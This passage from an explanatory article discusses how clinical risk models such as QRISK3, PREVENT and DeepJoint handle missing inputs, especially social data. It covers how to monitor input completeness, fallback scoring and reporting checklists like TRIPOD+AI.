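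The drop of 0.009 is small, and the margins of error for the two AUCs overlap. The extra false alarms are a bigger concern. With indicators, the network detected sepsis earlier but flagged more patients who never developed it, and staff who hear too many false alarms start to ignore them. Singh and colleagues point out that an earlier public competition on the same data penalised false alarms only lightly, which may explain why so many entrants used indicators. Scores in that competition fell substantially at a third hospital whose data the entrants had never seen. They fell further for models with elaborate missingness features than for those with simple indicators or none.

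These were laboratory tests and vital signs, but an indicator for a social form that staff complete late in a stay could mislead developers in the same way.

### A model that predicts the recording too

Some developers respond by removing all information about what staff recorded and when. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, argue that this can make a model less reliable in a new setting. Their network, DeepJoint, uses laboratory tests from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict the patient's survival, the time until the next tests, and which of 21 tests staff will carry out. Because all three predictions must use the same summary of the patient, that summary includes information about how staff decide which tests to run and when.

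Jeanselme and colleagues trained DeepJoint on patients admitted on weekdays and evaluated it on patients admitted at weekends, when clinical testing follows a different pattern. DeepJoint was more robust to this change than models that did not account for the recording process.

This doesn't contradict the sepsis result, since using an indicator as an input is different from having the network predict a recording pattern. But the weekend test is a mild form of recording shift, because the same hospital still orders the same tests, at different times and in different combinations. If a hospital stops asking about housing, the network has nothing to model. Social questions are also rarely asked in a sequence, so a network like DeepJoint would have little to learn from.

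### Noticing that an input has gone

Faulty inputs can go unnoticed for years. In 2016, it emerged that SystmOne, record software used by many English general practices, had been passing some patient data incorrectly to QRISK2, the previous version of the calculator. Practices had to recheck the patients whose scores might be wrong. ClinRisk warns users of its QRISK3 code that poor implementations can lead to the wrong patients getting treatment, and makes them responsible for checking their version against the original.

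The easiest check is for staff to run invented patients with known scores through the software after every update. At least one should have no postcode and another no recorded ethnicity. This takes a few hours to set up, but it can only find faults in the software, so it can't show that ward staff have stopped asking a question.

To detect that, an operator can log how often each input is recorded for each patient group. If the share of patients who answer the housing question fell from 70% to 60%, the drop would be clearly distinguishable from chance after about 190 patients. A hospital that discharges 250 patients a week would detect it within a week, but in a group with 25 discharges a week, such as speakers of one minority language, detection would take nearly eight weeks. Checking many inputs in many groups will also produce false alerts, and someone has to investigate every alert.

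The software must count blanks before it fills them in, or the log will show 100% completeness even after the data stop arriving. It should also track how the recorded answers change over time. If the share of patients recorded as unstably housed falls from 20% to zero in a month, the likely cause is that the software is filling in a default value.

Comparing predictions with outcomes reveals missing data much more slowly than a completeness log does. In the earlier example of a hospital that stops asking about housing, the model predicts 176 readmissions per 1,000 patients when 160 occur. Chance alone would often produce a difference of 11 in a group that size, so the hospital would need about 2,000 discharges, and another 30 days of follow-up, before the error was twice what chance would explain. The completeness log would show the problem in the first few days. For a model that predicts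 10-year heart risk, outcomes take so long to arrive that checking them is of little use for monitoring.

### What to do for a patient with a blank

An operator can withhold scores from patients whose records fall below a minimum level of completeness. This is sensible for essential inputs, and the American Heart Association's *PREVENT Equations Quickstart Guide* states that the equations aren't validated for people who lack a required value. For social inputs, the same rule can exclude the people most in need of help. In the earlier example, where 300 of 1,000 patients leave the housing question blank, it would deny scores to those 300, who account for 35% of readmissions.

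When a single social field is missing, a better rule is to calculate the score with every possible answer. The man in the PREVENT example could have a risk of 6.4%, 6.9% or 8.4%. These fall on both sides of the 7.5% threshold, so a receptionist should find his ZIP code. If all three risks were below 5%, nobody would need to look. This is a simple version of the sufficiency check that Jin and colleagues developed for whole records, and with three possible values it needs no imputation. The rule takes staff time and works only if the patient can be reached and is willing to answer.

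When the social input is unavailable, a fallback model that doesn't use it can still provide a score. PREVENT's basic version already does this. It would give the man a risk of 7.2% wherever he lived, which is reasonable on average but too low if his area is deprived. A hospital with its own model would have to build, test and update a second one. The hospital should also show doctors which model produced the score. Otherwise, a patient's risk could appear to change between visits only because a clerk had added an address.

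After any change in screening, such as a new form, a new question or the end of a reporting requirement, the operator should retest the model on patients seen since the change. Until enough outcomes have accumulated for the retest, the hospital has to choose between the fallback model and a main model that may no longer be accurate. The fallback is usually safer if the log shows a large fall in completeness.

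### Reporting guidance and American rules

TRIPOD+AI, a checklist published in 2024 for papers on prediction models, has items on how researchers handled missing data during development and how users should handle poor-quality or unavailable inputs once the model is in use. The second item is more useful to a hospital. For QRISK3, a full answer would state which Townsend score the software enters when there is no postcode. The checklist also covers known health inequalities and any steps the researchers took to make the model fair.

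PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for judging the quality and risk of bias of such studies. One of its questions is whether the researchers handled missing data appropriately. Neither document requires a model to have social inputs.

Since January 2025, American certification rules for health record software have gone further by requiring vendors that supply predictive tools to tell customers whether social data are among the inputs, how well the training data represent different groups, and how the vendor monitors accuracy and fairness. The rules appear to have no separate item on what the tool does when an input is blank. In December 2025, the federal office responsible proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation. A hospital that buys a model can write the same questions into the contract, along with one about blank inputs, so that the vendor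 has to answer them regardless of the federal rules.

Published studies offer hospitals little help. *AI Trustworthiness in the Perioperative Period for Patients with Serious Illness* (Maheta, Ross and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 studies of machine learning around the time of surgery, with 714,253 participants in total. Almost all the studies were about cancer patients, and 73 aimed to predict how patients would fare. Only two discussed racial or ethnic disparities.

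Maheta and colleagues list five studies under the omission of socially or clinically relevant features, but only three of them named absent variables, such as smoking, insurance and other socioeconomic factors. Of the other two, one mentioned that methods exist for filling in missing values, and one raised concerns about inputs that depend on a doctor's judgement. Some of the other studies in the review may have had good social data and so no omission to report, but nothing in the review suggests that this was common. The review's search ended in July 2024, only three months after TRIPOD+AI appeared, so it can't show whether the new checklist has improved reporting.
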